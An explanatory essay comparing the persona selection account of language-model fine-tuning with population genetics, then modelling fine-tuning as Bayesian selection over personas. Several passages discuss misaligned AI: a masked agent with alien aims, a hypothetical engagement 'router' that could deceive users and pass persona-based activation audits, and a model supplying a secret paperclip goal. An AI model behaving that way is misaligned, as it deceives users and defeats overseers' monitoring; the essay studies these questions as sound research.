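# Whether fine-tuning selects existing personas or builds new objectives

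## The question and the two accounts

Large language models are neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time. Developers turn them into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in two stages. During pretraining, they train the network to predict the next word in a large collection of documents. During post-training, they train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. Researchers disagree about what post-training does to the pretrained network.

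On the selection account, post-training picks out a character that the model could already simulate and sharpens it. On the construction account, post-training can also build goal-directed machinery that belongs to no character from the pretraining text. Population geneticists face a similar question. A species can adapt to a new environment through gene variants that some members already carried or through mutations that arose after the environment changed, and geneticists have ways to tell the two apart. The parallel is useful because it turns an argument about what AI assistants really are into one about whether a trait existed before the training that made it common.

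### What a text predictor has to learn

A base model is a network that has only been pretrained. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that came next in the training text gets a higher probability. To generate text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

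This procedure isn't defined in terms of people, but people wrote most of the documents, and what a person writes next depends on what they believe and want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story that a base model at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, helped to write. Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has been trying to get it himself for months, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Continuing a story like this requires some representation of what Linda knows and what David wants.

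In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) trained a small network on a synthetic encyclopedia with three types of author. Some believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and the rest believe both sets, contradictions included. The encyclopedia had 10,000 articles of ten propositions, each written by a single author who was not named. The encyclopedia as a whole was incoherent, and so was the network's output as a whole, but individual generated articles were consistent with a type of author. Of these, 31% fitted the first type, 33% the second, and the remaining 36% only the third. By the fifth token of an article, a linear readout of the network's internal state identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that internal state at the start to the average for first-type articles, the network wrote first-type propositions 89% of the time.

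Researchers call those internal values activations. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends, activations change with every input. A direction is a pattern of increases and decreases across the activations, and steering means adding a direction to them, or removing it, while the model runs. Andreas also describes an early case from real text, in which Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. They found a single neuron whose value predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, though the network was never given star ratings. Holding the neuron at its highest or lowest value controlled the tone of the text the network then generated. For larger models, researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that split activations into separate features, only a few of which are active at a time.

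A persona is a character with stable traits that a model can simulate when it predicts text. It may be a real person, an invented one or a film robot. The pseudonymous writer janus, in *Simulators* (2022), compares the model to a law of physics and the characters to the things that move according to it. A good enough predictor can simulate agents with any goals, even two opposed agents in the same scene, without sharing those goals. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, add that the model need not settle on one character. They give the example of a chatbot that is asked to think of an object for a game of twenty questions. If the player gives up and has the chatbot generate its final answer more than once, it will sometimes name different objects, each consistent with its earlier answers. In their view, a conversation gradually narrows a distribution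 of possible speakers in the same way.

### What post-training changes

A base model can act like an assistant if its input looks like a transcript of a conversation with one. Askell and colleagues (2021) put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request and had the model continue the text. Post-training changes the model's weights so that it acts like an assistant without the sample conversations.

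In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect good answers and train the model to predict them, by much the same rule as in pretraining. In preference training, people or another model compare candidate answers, and training makes the favoured kind more probable. What wins is whatever the raters like, which may not be what anyone wanted over the long run: as *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* points out, a rater who is scoring for helpfulness may prefer the more agreeable reply to the one with the hard truth in it. Reinforcement learning uses a score for results. The model attempts a task, say repairing a program, an automatic check grades the attempt, and training strengthens whatever the model did when it succeeded. (Preference training often runs on reinforcement learning algorithms too, so the terms overlap. The difference that counts here is where the score comes from.)

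When a model is trained on a written demonstration, one can always imagine an author who would have written it. Reinforcement learning can instead reward a model for passing a test, and a pass does not show who or what achieved it. The argument about new objectives is therefore mostly about reinforcement learning.

Fine-tuning methods also differ in how much of the network they alter. Full fine-tuning can change all the weights. LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources, freezes the weights and learns a small correction, restricted to a low-rank matrix, that it adds to them. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026), for instance, each persona has its own LoRA adapter on one shared frozen model, and each adapter's correction starts at zero.

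### The persona selection model

The most explicit version of the selection account is the persona selection model (PSM), which Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic published in February 2026. Later experimental papers have taken it up, including *Story Imprinting* (2026), which fine-tuned models on stories about human characters.

The formal statement in *The persona selection model* has four parts. First, pretraining teaches the model a distribution over personas, which includes rival hypotheses about the figure labelled "Assistant" in a dialogue, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Second, post-training updates this distribution, treating each training example as evidence. An example that pairs input x with response y adds weight to hypotheses that predict the Assistant would give that response, and takes weight from hypotheses that predict the opposite. Third, the result is still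 a distribution, so chance and the content of a conversation still affect which Assistant appears. Fourth, the Assistant's behaviour is a key factor in what the whole system does, so anyone trying to predict the system should ask "What would the Assistant do?"

Marks and colleagues apply this to emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples such as insecure code. They reason that a character who slips vulnerabilities into a client's program is more likely than most to be malicious elsewhere. They find the stricter view that fine-tuning is only statistical conditioning somewhat too strong for the evidence.

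Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant explains everything the system does. They also accept that post-training can teach new capabilities. No character in the pretraining text knew Anthropic's syntax for tool calls, the format in which a model asks other software to do something, so the model has to learn it in post-training. On PSM, it learns this as a fact about what the Assistant can do. They do not assume a single coherent Assistant across all contexts, and they accept that models sometimes drop out of character. Given only the literal string {prompt} as a query, Claude Opus 4.5 carried on as though it were in the middle of a Python script. The model may also simulate the Assistant badly. When a model with advanced mathematical abilities asserts that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, Marks and colleagues compare it to an author whose own ignorance shows in a clever character's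 lines.

Each of these allowances is reasonable, but together they make PSM hard to refute, because a behaviour that looks inhuman can be explained as a new skill, a lapse or a bad imitation. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, makes a claim that is easier to refute. It states that the refinements of post-training happen "roughly within the space of existing personas". A goal from well outside that space would be evidence against that claim.

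Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writers, including Andreas, janus, Shanahan and colleagues, and the pseudonymous nostalgebraist. In *the void* (2025), nostalgebraist describes how little developers first specified about the assistant character and how later writing about chatbots filled it in. Shanahan and colleagues limited their argument to the base model, before any fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. PSM extends the idea to the finished assistant, which is the part in dispute.

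### Goals without characters

The case for construction starts from networks that had no pretraining. Silver and colleagues (2017) trained networks from random weights to superhuman play at chess, shogi and Go without using any human games. Marks and colleagues cite this result and accept that, without pretraining, any agency the networks acquired cannot have come from a persona.

Work on Sokoban suggests that a network of this sort can have goals, not just a large stock of reflexes. In this puzzle the player pushes boxes around a grid and cannot pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network that had learned the game by a generic method, with no planning procedure built in. They located planning concepts in its activations, followed plans as they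 formed, and then intervened on the plans to confirm that they causally affected the agent's moves. The network's planning looked much like a search running forwards and backwards in parallel.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found a plan inside the network that predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead. At the start of a level, the network would pace in cycles, which gave it extra computation, and the paper showed that training had given it an incentive to do so. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), giving the network extra computation by showing it the opening position ten times before it moves improves its solve rate by 4.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues also extended their network to puzzles much larger than those it had trained on.

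So reward alone can produce planning towards an outcome, even in a network with no characters to draw on. Reinforcement learning applies the same kind of pressure to a language model, and earlier training on text prediction does not rule out the same result. In *Simulators*, janus notes that with ordinary reinforcement learning the trained network and the agent tend to be the same thing, whereas in a text predictor the agent is a temporary product of the prompt. After a predictor has been trained on rewards for long enough, it is no longer obvious which description applies.

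The Sokoban results show that construction can happen, but a language model can instead reuse personas from pretraining, which the Sokoban network didn't have. Marks and colleagues give several reasons to expect reuse. Pretraining covers agents with so many different aims that the ability to simulate them already serves as general machinery for pursuing goals. Post-training consists almost entirely of dialogues, and it calls for behaviour that a helpful, knowledgeable person could produce. And deep learning probably favours adapting what the model has already learned, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes in different vertebrates.

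The argument from dialogues depends on what developers choose to train. Marks and colleagues think it could fail for models that run hundreds of scattered factories or work directly from industrial sensors and genomic data. They also expect much longer post-training to give non-persona agency more opportunity to develop. They did not sense that PSM became a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they present this as an intuition.

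### From the masked agent to the neutral simulator

Even if assistants enact a persona, it is an open question whether anything else in the system has goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of answers. At one extreme, the language model is itself an agent, with aims that may be quite alien, and it plays the Assistant only because doing so serves those aims. The usual image is of a shoggoth, a tentacled monster, holding up a friendly mask. On this view, the Assistant's personality would be a poor guide to behavior in unusual situations, where the model might stop playing the role.

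At the other end, the model is like an operating system or a simulation engine, and the Assistant is like a person inside the simulation. Only the person has goals. Post-training may change the engine slightly, for example by adding something like a content filter, but it doesn't give the engine goals. Shanahan and colleagues took this position about base models in 2023, insisting that the simulator has no agency, "not even in a degraded sense".

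Later evidence bears most directly on the middle position. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to keep users engaged. The model might learn to maintain several personas with different interests, continually estimate how likely the user is to be getting bored, and switch personas when the estimate gets too high. *The persona selection model* calls this mechanism a router. The system as a whole would behave as if it had the goal of keeping users engaged, even though none of the personas had that goal. A router could also produce deception without any persona telling a lie. Marks and colleagues expect routers to be limited. The mechanism could be simple pattern-matching, it might break down far from its training conditions, and the behaviour at any moment would still be that of some persona. Its effective goal would probably be easy to guess from what the developer rewarded.

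These are points on a scale, and a router could in principle become more sophisticated as training continues. Marks and colleagues also consider personas behind the persona, such as an actor who plays the Assistant and slants the performance. Such an actor would make the model's behavior harder to predict, but it is still a character, so it is consistent with the selection account.

### Skill, persona and objective

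Arguments about whether post-training creates anything new often go wrong because "anything" is too broad. A new skill is something the system could not do before, such as writing tool calls. Marks and colleagues cite Donoway and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned small pretrained models on hard chess puzzles and found that the models seemed to acquire the ability from scratch. Both accounts are compatible with that result, because an existing persona may learn a new skill.

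A persona changes when a different character appears or when the same character's traits shift, as when the assistant becomes blunter or more anxious to please. Both accounts also allow for this.

An objective is an outcome that the system's behaviour reliably brings about across changed circumstances, whether or not any persona wants it. The engagement router has one. One can test this by making persona swaps ineffective. Engagement is an objective if the system then finds another way to hold the user's attention, but the swapping is only a habit if it continues regardless. Marks and colleagues explicitly separate skills from personas. They only imply the distinction between personas and objectives, when they ask where an assistant's agency sits, but that distinction decides between the two accounts.

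The personas learned in pretraining have objectives too, so evidence for construction requires an objective that none of them already had. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning for it with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model supplied the goal of making paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this. The model most likely took the goal from writing about AI risk, where making paperclips is the stock goal of runaway AIs. If training gradually reshaped the Assistant until it resembled nobody in the pretraining text, the result would be harder to classify, because it would descend from an existing character but might have new aims.

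The answer matters for predicting and auditing these systems. If the Assistant accounts for all of a model's behavior, making the model safe means ensuring that this one character has safe intentions, and the dangers should be familiar ones such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. Auditors could learn how the model represents these traits from the many human examples in its training text, then watch for them. Anthropic already monitors activations for chosen traits, including deception, in its pre-release audits. But if reinforcement learning had built a router that chooses among personas, the router could pass such an audit, because each persona it used might be sincere.

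Interpretability tools may also bias the evidence. Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from pretraining could be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates. If so, researchers who look inside an assistant will mostly find features from pretraining, even if post-training has also created new ones.

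## How biologists tell old variants from new mutations

Geneticists usually find a gene variant after nearly every member of a population already carries it. If they see signs that natural selection made it common, they have to work out whether it existed before selection began to favour it, much as someone studying a finished AI assistant has to work out whether its persona existed before fine-tuning. A variant that was already present is called standing variation, and one that arose later is called a new mutation. Because the distinction depends on when selection began, a variant that is thousands of years old can still count as new.

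### Selection and chance

An allele, or variant, is one version of a gene. Flies, people and most other animals carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent, so a population of N individuals has 2N copies. An allele's frequency is its share of those copies. Fitness is the average number of offspring that individuals of one genetic type leave, relative to other types. The selection coefficient, s, measures how much an allele adds to fitness. If s = 0.001, individuals with one copy of the allele leave 0.1% more offspring on average than those with none.

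A useful allele can still disappear. Its only carrier may die young, or may happen to pass on the other copy of the gene each time. Geneticists call such random changes in frequency drift. If the allele survives this stage it may eventually reach a frequency of 100%, which is called fixation. In 1957 Motoo Kimura derived an approximation for the probability of that outcome. For an allele that starts at frequency x, and that adds s to fitness with one copy and 2s with two, it is

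u(x) = (1 − exp(−4Nsx)) / (1 − exp(−4Ns)).

In a population of 10,000 with a selection coefficient of s = 0.001, 4Ns = 40. A new mutation starts as one copy among 20,000 and has about a 0.2% chance of fixation, so it is usually lost even though selection favors it. An allele already at 5% has about an 86% chance. Without selection, the chances would equal the starting frequencies, 0.005% and 5%, so selection makes the new mutation about 40 times more likely to become fixed.

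### When each source is likelier

An allele that was useless or harmful until recently will often start at a frequency below the 5% assumed above. Hermisson and Pennings (2005), in *Soft Sweeps*, averaged over the frequencies expected for such an allele when the environment suddenly changes in its favour. If the allele arose once, had no effect on fitness before the change and is still present when the change happens, its average probability of fixation is roughly ln(4Ns)/ln(2N), or 37% in the population above. Making the allele ten times as beneficial raises this to about 60%, whereas the chance for a single new copy rises tenfold, from 0.2% to 2%. The new mutations that survive drift therefore mostly have large effects, while many more alleles with small effects become fixed from standing variation.

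New mutations keep arising, so the chance that a population adapts through them grows over time. Hermisson and Pennings also calculated how long it takes for this chance to match the one that standing variation provided at the start. The time is about ln(1 + R)/s generations, where R compares the allele's present benefit with the drift and selection that acted on it before. For the formerly neutral allele with s = 0.001, this is about 3,700 generations. It falls to about 600 if the benefit is ten times as large, and to about 680 if the allele used to be as harmful as it is now helpful.

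The mutation rate cancels out of this waiting time, but it affects whether the allele that spreads comes from standing variation or a new mutation. When mutation produces the allele often and selection on it is strong, copies are almost certain to be present already, and they get a head start. Standing variation is also the main source when selection is weak both before and after the change. New mutations are most likely to be the source when selection is strong and mutation rarely produces the allele. The distinction is less meaningful in a large enough population, because nearly every possible change to a single position in the DNA may exist somewhere in the species at any time, as *Evidence that Adaptation in Drosophila Is Not Limited by Mutation* (2010) reports for fruit flies.

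### Three tests of origin

These probabilities don't establish whether a particular allele was an old variant or a new mutation. Barrett and Schluter (2008), in *Adaptation from standing genetic variation*, review three ways to find out and consider none of them infallible.

To test whether an allele is old, biologists can look for it in the ancestral population. The brown rat evolved resistance to the poison warfarin within a few decades, and several resistance variants occur in wild rats across Europe. However, interbreeding can also carry an allele from the adapted population back into the ancestral one. The evidence for an old variant is stronger if the same allele became fixed in several populations that split off independently and have no contact with each other, because the same mutation is unlikely to have arisen in all of them.

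Biologists can miss an existing variant if they look for the trait instead of the allele. Oldfield mice on the beaches of Florida's Gulf Coast have pale coats, whereas their mainland relatives are dark. Two genes, *Agouti* and *Mc1r*, account for most of the difference. Mice with two copies of the dark *Agouti* allele have fully pigmented hair whichever version of *Mc1r* they carry. A pale *Mc1r* allele could therefore persist on the mainland without producing any pale mice. When Barrett and Schluter wrote, nobody had established whether it did.

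Geneticists can tell old variants from new mutations more clearly when they can measure an allele's age. Sea-dwelling threespine sticklebacks have 32 to 36 bony plates along their sides, and the freshwater populations they founded after the last Ice Age have zero to nine. The same gene, *Eda*, reduced the armour in every freshwater population that researchers sampled. They compared DNA sequences and dated the low-armour allele to more than two million years ago, but the lakes are only about 10,000 years old. The allele still occurs at low frequency in the sea. It is hard to see how a new mutation could explain both the allele's age and its presence in the ancestral population.

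The remaining test uses the DNA around the allele. Neighbouring variants on a chromosome usually pass to offspring together. Recombination, the exchange of segments between paired chromosomes when an animal makes eggs or sperm, gradually separates them. A new mutation arises on one chromosome. If it spreads quickly, the neighbouring variants on that chromosome spread with it and replace the alternatives. This process, called a selective sweep, leaves a stretch of DNA with little diversity. An older allele has had more time to recombine onto other chromosomes and may have arisen more than once, so its sweep tends to leave a narrower and shallower dip in diversity, with more of the neighbouring variants at intermediate frequencies.

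A population's history can leave similar traces. Rapid growth produces an excess of rare variants, much as the sweep of a new mutation does. A population divided into separate groups can have many variants at intermediate frequencies, as if selection had acted on an old allele. Barrett and Schluter therefore recommend backing up this test with other evidence.

### Running evolution several times

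Biologists can start several laboratory populations from the same founders and see whether they change in the same way. If the founders carried an allele, selection should tend to raise its frequency in all the populations at about the same time, whereas a new mutation will probably appear in only one.

*Multiple mechanisms drive genomic adaptation to extreme O2 levels in Drosophila melanogaster* (Iranmehr, Stobdan and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on nine fruit fly populations bred from 27 inbred lines. Three populations lived with less and less oxygen, three with more and more, and three in normal air. The experiment ran for over 18 years, with the flies' DNA sequenced at intervals up to generation 180. Nine regions of the genome, five in the low-oxygen flies and four in the high-oxygen flies, showed a selective sweep in all three populations under the same conditions. The variants'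 frequencies rose in parallel, as one would expect if the variants came from the founders.

Six other sweeps began late, each in only one population. The team had simulated how long an existing variant could take to start spreading, and they counted a sweep as late only if the probability of such a delay was below one in a thousand. Even so, one of the six came from recombination, which had joined two existing stretches of DNA into a better combination, rather than from a new mutation. In this setting, a late sweep in only one population points to something the founders lacked, which may be a new arrangement of existing DNA.

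Timing alone would also have led the researchers to mistake old variants for new mutations. Three of the shared sweeps in the low-oxygen flies began only around generation 60, but they began together in all three populations. Iranmehr and colleagues conclude that the changing oxygen level had started to favour variants that were already present. An early sweep in just one population would also be ambiguous, since drift might have removed the same founding allele from the others.

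### Inferring origin from present-day DNA

Researchers use simulations of human history to infer how an allele became common. In *Distinguishing between Selective Sweeps from Standing Variation*, Peter, Huerta-Sanchez and Nielsen (2012) compared three possible histories: selection on a new mutation, selection on an allele that had first drifted to some frequency up to 20%, and no selection at all. They ran 100,000 simulations of each history, varying the strength of selection and other unknowns. They summarised the resulting DNA patterns with standard statistics, such as how much diversity remained near the allele, and used the 100 simulations closest to the real data to estimate the probability of each history.

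They applied the method to seven human genes that earlier work had identified as targets of selection.

| Gene | Associated with | Source according to Peter and colleagues | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LCT* | Digesting milk sugar in adulthood | New mutation | 99% |
| *EDAR* | Form of hair and teeth | New mutation | 88% |
| *ADH1B* | Breaking down alcohol | New mutation | 78% |
| *ASPM* | Brain size | Standing variation | 87% |
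| *PSCA* | Bladder and pancreatic cancer | Standing variation | 86% |
| *TRPV6* | Absorbing calcium | Undecided | 55% standing, 45% new |
| *G6PD* | Resistance to malaria | None of the histories fits | – |

Other evidence supports some of these results. The *PSCA* allele occurs in populations worldwide, as expected of an old variant, and Peter and colleagues estimate that it is about 191,000 years old but came under selection only about 8,000 years ago. The result for *ADH1B* is less certain. Its favoured allele is common in both East and West Asia but rare in between, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of standing variation.

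Whether an allele counts as old or new can depend on the population, as *LCT* shows. The *LCT* allele that lets many European adults digest milk is also present in the Middle East, where cattle-keeping began earlier. Barrett and Schluter infer that Middle Eastern populations probably supplied it to Europe as standing variation. Peter and colleagues are almost certain that selection favoured it from soon after it arose, around 11,000 years ago (though their range runs from 1,500 to 65,000 years). Both could be right, since the allele could have been new when dairy farmers first benefited from it but already old when it reached Europe.

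Peter and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true history. They measured selection as α = 4Ns, with s here meaning the advantage of having two copies. Below α = 100, the method could not reliably tell selection from drift. Between 100 and 500, it could detect selection but not identify where the allele had come from. It had reasonable power to identify the source only at around α = 1,000, and only if an old allele had started at a frequency above about 5%. When selection began on an allele at 1%, the method classified it as a new mutation.

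The allele in the worked example above has an 86% chance of spreading through the whole population from a frequency of 5%, but its α is only 80, so this method could not reliably detect that selection had been involved, let alone identify which kind.

More genomic data may not help biologists tell an old variant from a new mutation. Selection affects the surrounding DNA only by changing the frequency of the favoured allele, so if an old allele and a new mutation follow the same frequency path over time, biologists cannot use genomic data to distinguish them. The two paths are nearly the same when selection is weak or the old allele starts out rare. Other kinds of evidence can help, such as ancient DNA that shows the allele before selection began.

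### The dispute over soft sweeps

Much of the argument about old and new variants has been about hard and soft sweeps. In a hard sweep, all the surviving copies of the favoured allele descend from one copy on one genetic background. In a soft sweep, several copies on different backgrounds spread together. Standing variation can produce hard sweeps. Of the nine shared sweeps in the oxygen experiment, which relied on variants from the founders, Iranmehr and colleagues classified seven as hard. New mutations can also produce soft sweeps, so a soft sweep is not a clear sign of standing variation, as Hermisson and Pennings warned from the start. HIV mutates so fast that several new copies of a useful mutation can spread at once, and *Haplotype and diversity signatures of ultra-soft selective sweeps in HIV-1* (2026) is about sweeps from large numbers of separate mutations.

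The case for soft sweeps in humans rests largely on work by Schrider and Kern (2017). In *Soft Sweeps Are the Dominant Mode of Adaptation in the Human Genome*, they trained a classifier on simulated genomes and applied it to six present-day populations. It found 1,927 sweeps and labelled 92.2% of them as soft. In *Detection of hard and soft selective sweeps from Drosophila melanogaster*, Garud, Messer and Petrov (2021) defended an earlier scan of fruit fly genomes. The scan had rediscovered three known soft sweeps, and its 50 strongest candidates all looked much more like soft sweeps than hard ones.

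The critics think the methods detect soft sweeps whether or not there are any. Harris, Sackman and Jensen (2018), in *On the unfounded enthusiasm for soft selective sweeps II*, examined the approaches used in studies of humans, flies and HIV. In simulations, all three often reported soft sweeps when the data contained only hard sweeps or no selection. Johri, Stephan and Jensen (2022), in *Soft selective sweeps*, add that any set of measurements has extreme values, so the most unusual regions of a genome aren't evidence of a sweep unless we know how unusual they would be without one. They think the fly data fit soft sweeps, hard sweeps and a history without either too well to distinguish between them.

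Elhaik and Graur (2021), in *On the Unfounded Enthusiasm for Soft Selective Sweeps III*, go further and reject the classifier used on human genomes because it was trained on simulated examples rather than real DNA with a known history. That seems too strict, since nobody recorded the history of these genomes and Peter and colleagues also had to rely on simulations. The more serious objection is that the classifier can mislabel hard sweeps as soft when the simulations assume the wrong population history, in which case the 92.2% figure may mostly measure that error.

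Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. *The persistence and loss of hard selective sweeps amid admixture* (2026) used a neural network to classify 58 sweeps found in ancient and modern human DNA, and all 58 were classified as hard. A conservative correction for soft sweeps mistaken for hard ones changes this to 83% hard and 15% soft. Schrider and Kern had also found more hard sweeps outside Africa than within it, but at most 6.5% of the sweeps outside Africa were hard. A gap this wide within one species suggests that at least one of the methods is badly off. *Soft Selective Sweeps Predominate in the Yellow Fever Mosquito Aedes aegypti* (2026) reports very few hard sweeps. Large populations should have more soft sweeps, since more mutations arise in them, but the same paper notes that a hard sweep can look soft when a species is spread over a wide area and individuals rarely move far.

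Johri and colleagues suggest that whether a sweep is hard or soft depends on whether the favoured allele was rare or common when selection began, which is slightly different from whether it was old or new. A rare old allele starts at almost the same frequency as a new mutation. This fits Peter and colleagues' simulations, and it means that even a reliable count of soft sweeps would not give the share of adaptation that came from standing variation.

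### Traits that change together

Breeders rarely need to know which alleles they are selecting. Traits such as body weight respond within a few generations, too quickly for new mutations to contribute much, so breeders can predict the response from the variation already in the herd or flock. The multivariate breeder's equation does this for several traits at once:

Δz = Gβ.

Here Δz lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. The selection gradient β is the strength of selection on each trait, with the others held constant. G is a matrix of genetic variation. Its diagonal entries are the variances, which measure how widely individuals differ in each trait for genetic reasons. The other entries are covariances, which measure how much pairs of traits vary together.

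Suppose a farmer selects chicks for weight and pays no attention to leg length. Let the genetic variance be 4 for weight in grams and 3 for leg length in millimetres, with a covariance of 2, and let the selection gradient be 0.1 for weight and 0 for legs. Then

- change in weight = 4 × 0.1 + 2 × 0 = 0.4 grams
- change in leg length = 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0 = 0.2 millimetres.

The legs grow longer even though the farmer never selected for leg length, which biologists call a correlated response. To keep leg length constant, the farmer would have to select against longer legs with a gradient of about −0.067, and the gain in weight would then fall by a third, to about 0.27 grams. If the two traits were perfectly correlated genetically, no amount of selection on existing variation could change one without the other. The equation predicts the next few generations well but not the distant future, because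 selection, drift and mutation all change G.

Two traits can covary because a single gene affects both, or because separate genes for them lie close together on a chromosome and tend to be inherited together. Genes this close together can also produce hitchhiking, in which a neutral or even slightly harmful allele becomes common because it sits next to a favoured one. The same process creates the dip in diversity around a sweep. In their human data, Schrider and Kern found that fairly common variants with predicted harmful effects were about 1.3 times as frequent as expected near hard sweeps and 1.1 times as frequent near soft ones. This excess is small and depends on the disputed classifier.

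An allele can spread without ever having been useful if it lies near a useful one on the same chromosome. Biologists can test for this by looking for individuals in which recombination has separated the two alleles. An allele that was only hitchhiking gives no advantage by itself. When one gene affects two traits, recombination cannot separate them, and the second trait continues to change with the first.

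### When existing variation runs out

Selection uses up the variation it works on. As the favoured alleles approach fixation, individuals differ less and less, the entries in G shrink, and the response to selection slows down and, without new mutations, eventually stops.

Barton and Sachdeva (2024), in *Limits to selection on standing variation in an asexual population*, worked out how far selection on existing variation can raise fitness in the simplest case, a population that reproduces by copying, without mutation or recombination. The whole population eventually descends from one of the original individuals, so the total gain is that individual's fitness minus the original average.

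The fittest individual's descendants usually don't take over the population, because even a very fit type begins as a single copy and can vanish by chance in the first few generations. When fitness follows a bell curve and selection is strong relative to drift, the eventual winner is on average 2 to 3 standard deviations above the mean, over a wide range of conditions. In one simulated population of 100,000, the winner was 3.3 standard deviations above the mean, although the best of that many random draws would typically be more than 4 above. The winner had 569 copies after 1,000 generations and had replaced everyone else by generation 17,000. With a distribution that produces more extreme individuals, the average winner was 3 to 7 standard deviations above the mean. When selection is weak relative to drift, the expected gain is less than one standard deviation and roughly equals the population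 size times the initial variance in log fitness, whatever the shape of the distribution.

Sexual populations have a limit too, but it can lie far outside the original range, because recombination brings together useful alleles from different individuals. In the oxygen experiment, air with 4% oxygen killed the founding lines, yet their descendants were living in it by about generation 32. That left little time for new mutations to arise and spread, so most of the adaptation up to that point probably came from alleles the founders already had. A population that can do more than any of its founders could may therefore not have needed a new mutation.

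## Fine-tuning as selection over a mixture of personas

An equation can describe the selection account of fine-tuning, much as the breeder's equation describes a flock's response to selection. Suppose that a base model has learned n personas. Persona k gives the response y to a prompt x with probability pₖ(y | x), and the model assigns that persona a weight wₖ. The weights add up to 1, and the model's own probability for the response is a weighted average:

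p(y | x) = w₁p₁(y | x) + w₂p₂(y | x) + … + wₙpₙ(y | x).

The small network that Andreas trained on a synthetic encyclopedia behaved much like this, with three types of author as the personas.

Now suppose that developers train the model on one prompt and response. In the simplest version of the selection account, training multiplies each persona's weight by the probability that the persona gave to the response. It then divides by the total, so that the weights add up to 1 again:

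new wₖ = wₖ pₖ(y | x) / p(y | x).

This is Bayes' rule, with the personas as hypotheses and the training example as evidence. It is also the replicator equation, which biologists use for selection without mutation in a very large population. In that equation, a type's new frequency is its old frequency times its fitness, divided by the population's mean fitness. Harper, in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009), and Shalizi, in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), noticed the match independently. Shalizi describes updating as "natural selection, without variation". Bayes' rule is simpler than the replicator equation because an animal's fitness may depend on how common the other types are, whereas how well a hypothesis predicts the evidence does not depend on how probable its rivals are.

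The match fails once mutation enters. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, credits this result to Akyıldız, in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017), and goes on to split the change in a population's mean fitness into two parts. For organisms that reproduce by copying in a constant environment,

change in mean fitness = (variance in fitness) / (mean fitness) + (a term for the effects of mutation).

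Iacovacci writes about organisms, but the first term also applies directly to the mixture. Mean fitness in the mixture is the probability that the model gives to the training response, so reweighting can improve the model's predictions only to the extent that some personas predict that response better than others. If all of them predict it equally badly, any improvement has to come from changes within the personas or from parts of the model that belong to none of them.

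### How many examples it takes

When a mixture of two personas, one helpful and one malicious, is trained on examples that are twice as likely under the malicious one, each example doubles the malicious persona's odds. If its weight starts at 1%, its odds are 1 to 99. After six examples they are 64 to 99, a weight of 39%, and after the seventh its weight is 56%.

A persona that starts with a weight of one in a million needs 20 examples to pass one half. It is ten thousand times rarer than the first but needs only 13 more examples, because the weight grows exponentially while it is small. A persona with a weight of zero stays at zero however long training lasts, because each update only multiplies the existing weight.

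The one-in-a-million persona's rise looks sudden. Its probability is only 0.1% after ten examples, so anyone who samples a few dozen responses will probably see no sign of it, but after thirty examples it is 99.9%. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) predicts a curve of this shape when a model sees more and more examples of a persona in its prompt, with no change to its weights. In that paper's account, the examples act as evidence, while activation steering changes the prior probabilities and so makes the rise happen earlier or later. A behaviour that appears late and abruptly may therefore come from a persona that was present from the start.

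One training step may be only a partial Bayesian update. A simple way to represent this is to raise the probability each persona assigns to the training example to a power between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the persona's prior probability. At a power of 0.1, an example that would have doubled the malicious persona's odds raises them by about 7%.

| Starting weight | Examples needed, full update | Power of 0.1 | Power of 0.01 |
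|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 67 | 663 |
| One in a million | 20 | 200 | 1,994 |
| Zero | Never | Never | Never |

We therefore can't infer much about a persona's starting weight from the number of examples unless we also know the size of the updates. A persona that takes 200 examples to reach a weight of 50% could have started at one in a million with a power of 0.1, or at 20% with a power of 0.01.

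Gradient training may also penalise rare personas much more heavily than this table suggests. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) analyses a mixture in which each component has an adjustable score, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Ordinary gradient ascent changes component i's score at the rate

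wᵢ(rᵢ − R),

where rᵢ is the component's reward and R is the average reward. The replicator equation has no wᵢ in this place. Only the natural gradient, which allows for how strongly each score affects the output, recovers it. The additional factor makes a rare component's score rise very slowly, a weakness that *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) also describes for actions that a trained system has almost stopped taking.

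Both equations have exact solutions for two components with a constant reward gap. Under the replicator equation, a persona that starts at one in a million takes about three times as long to reach one half as a persona that starts at 1%. Under ordinary gradient ascent, it takes more than 9,000 times as long. Neither figure is a forecast, because a language model has no separate score for each persona. But if real models behave like the gradient-ascent equation, selection will work well on fairly common personas and hardly at all on very rare ones.

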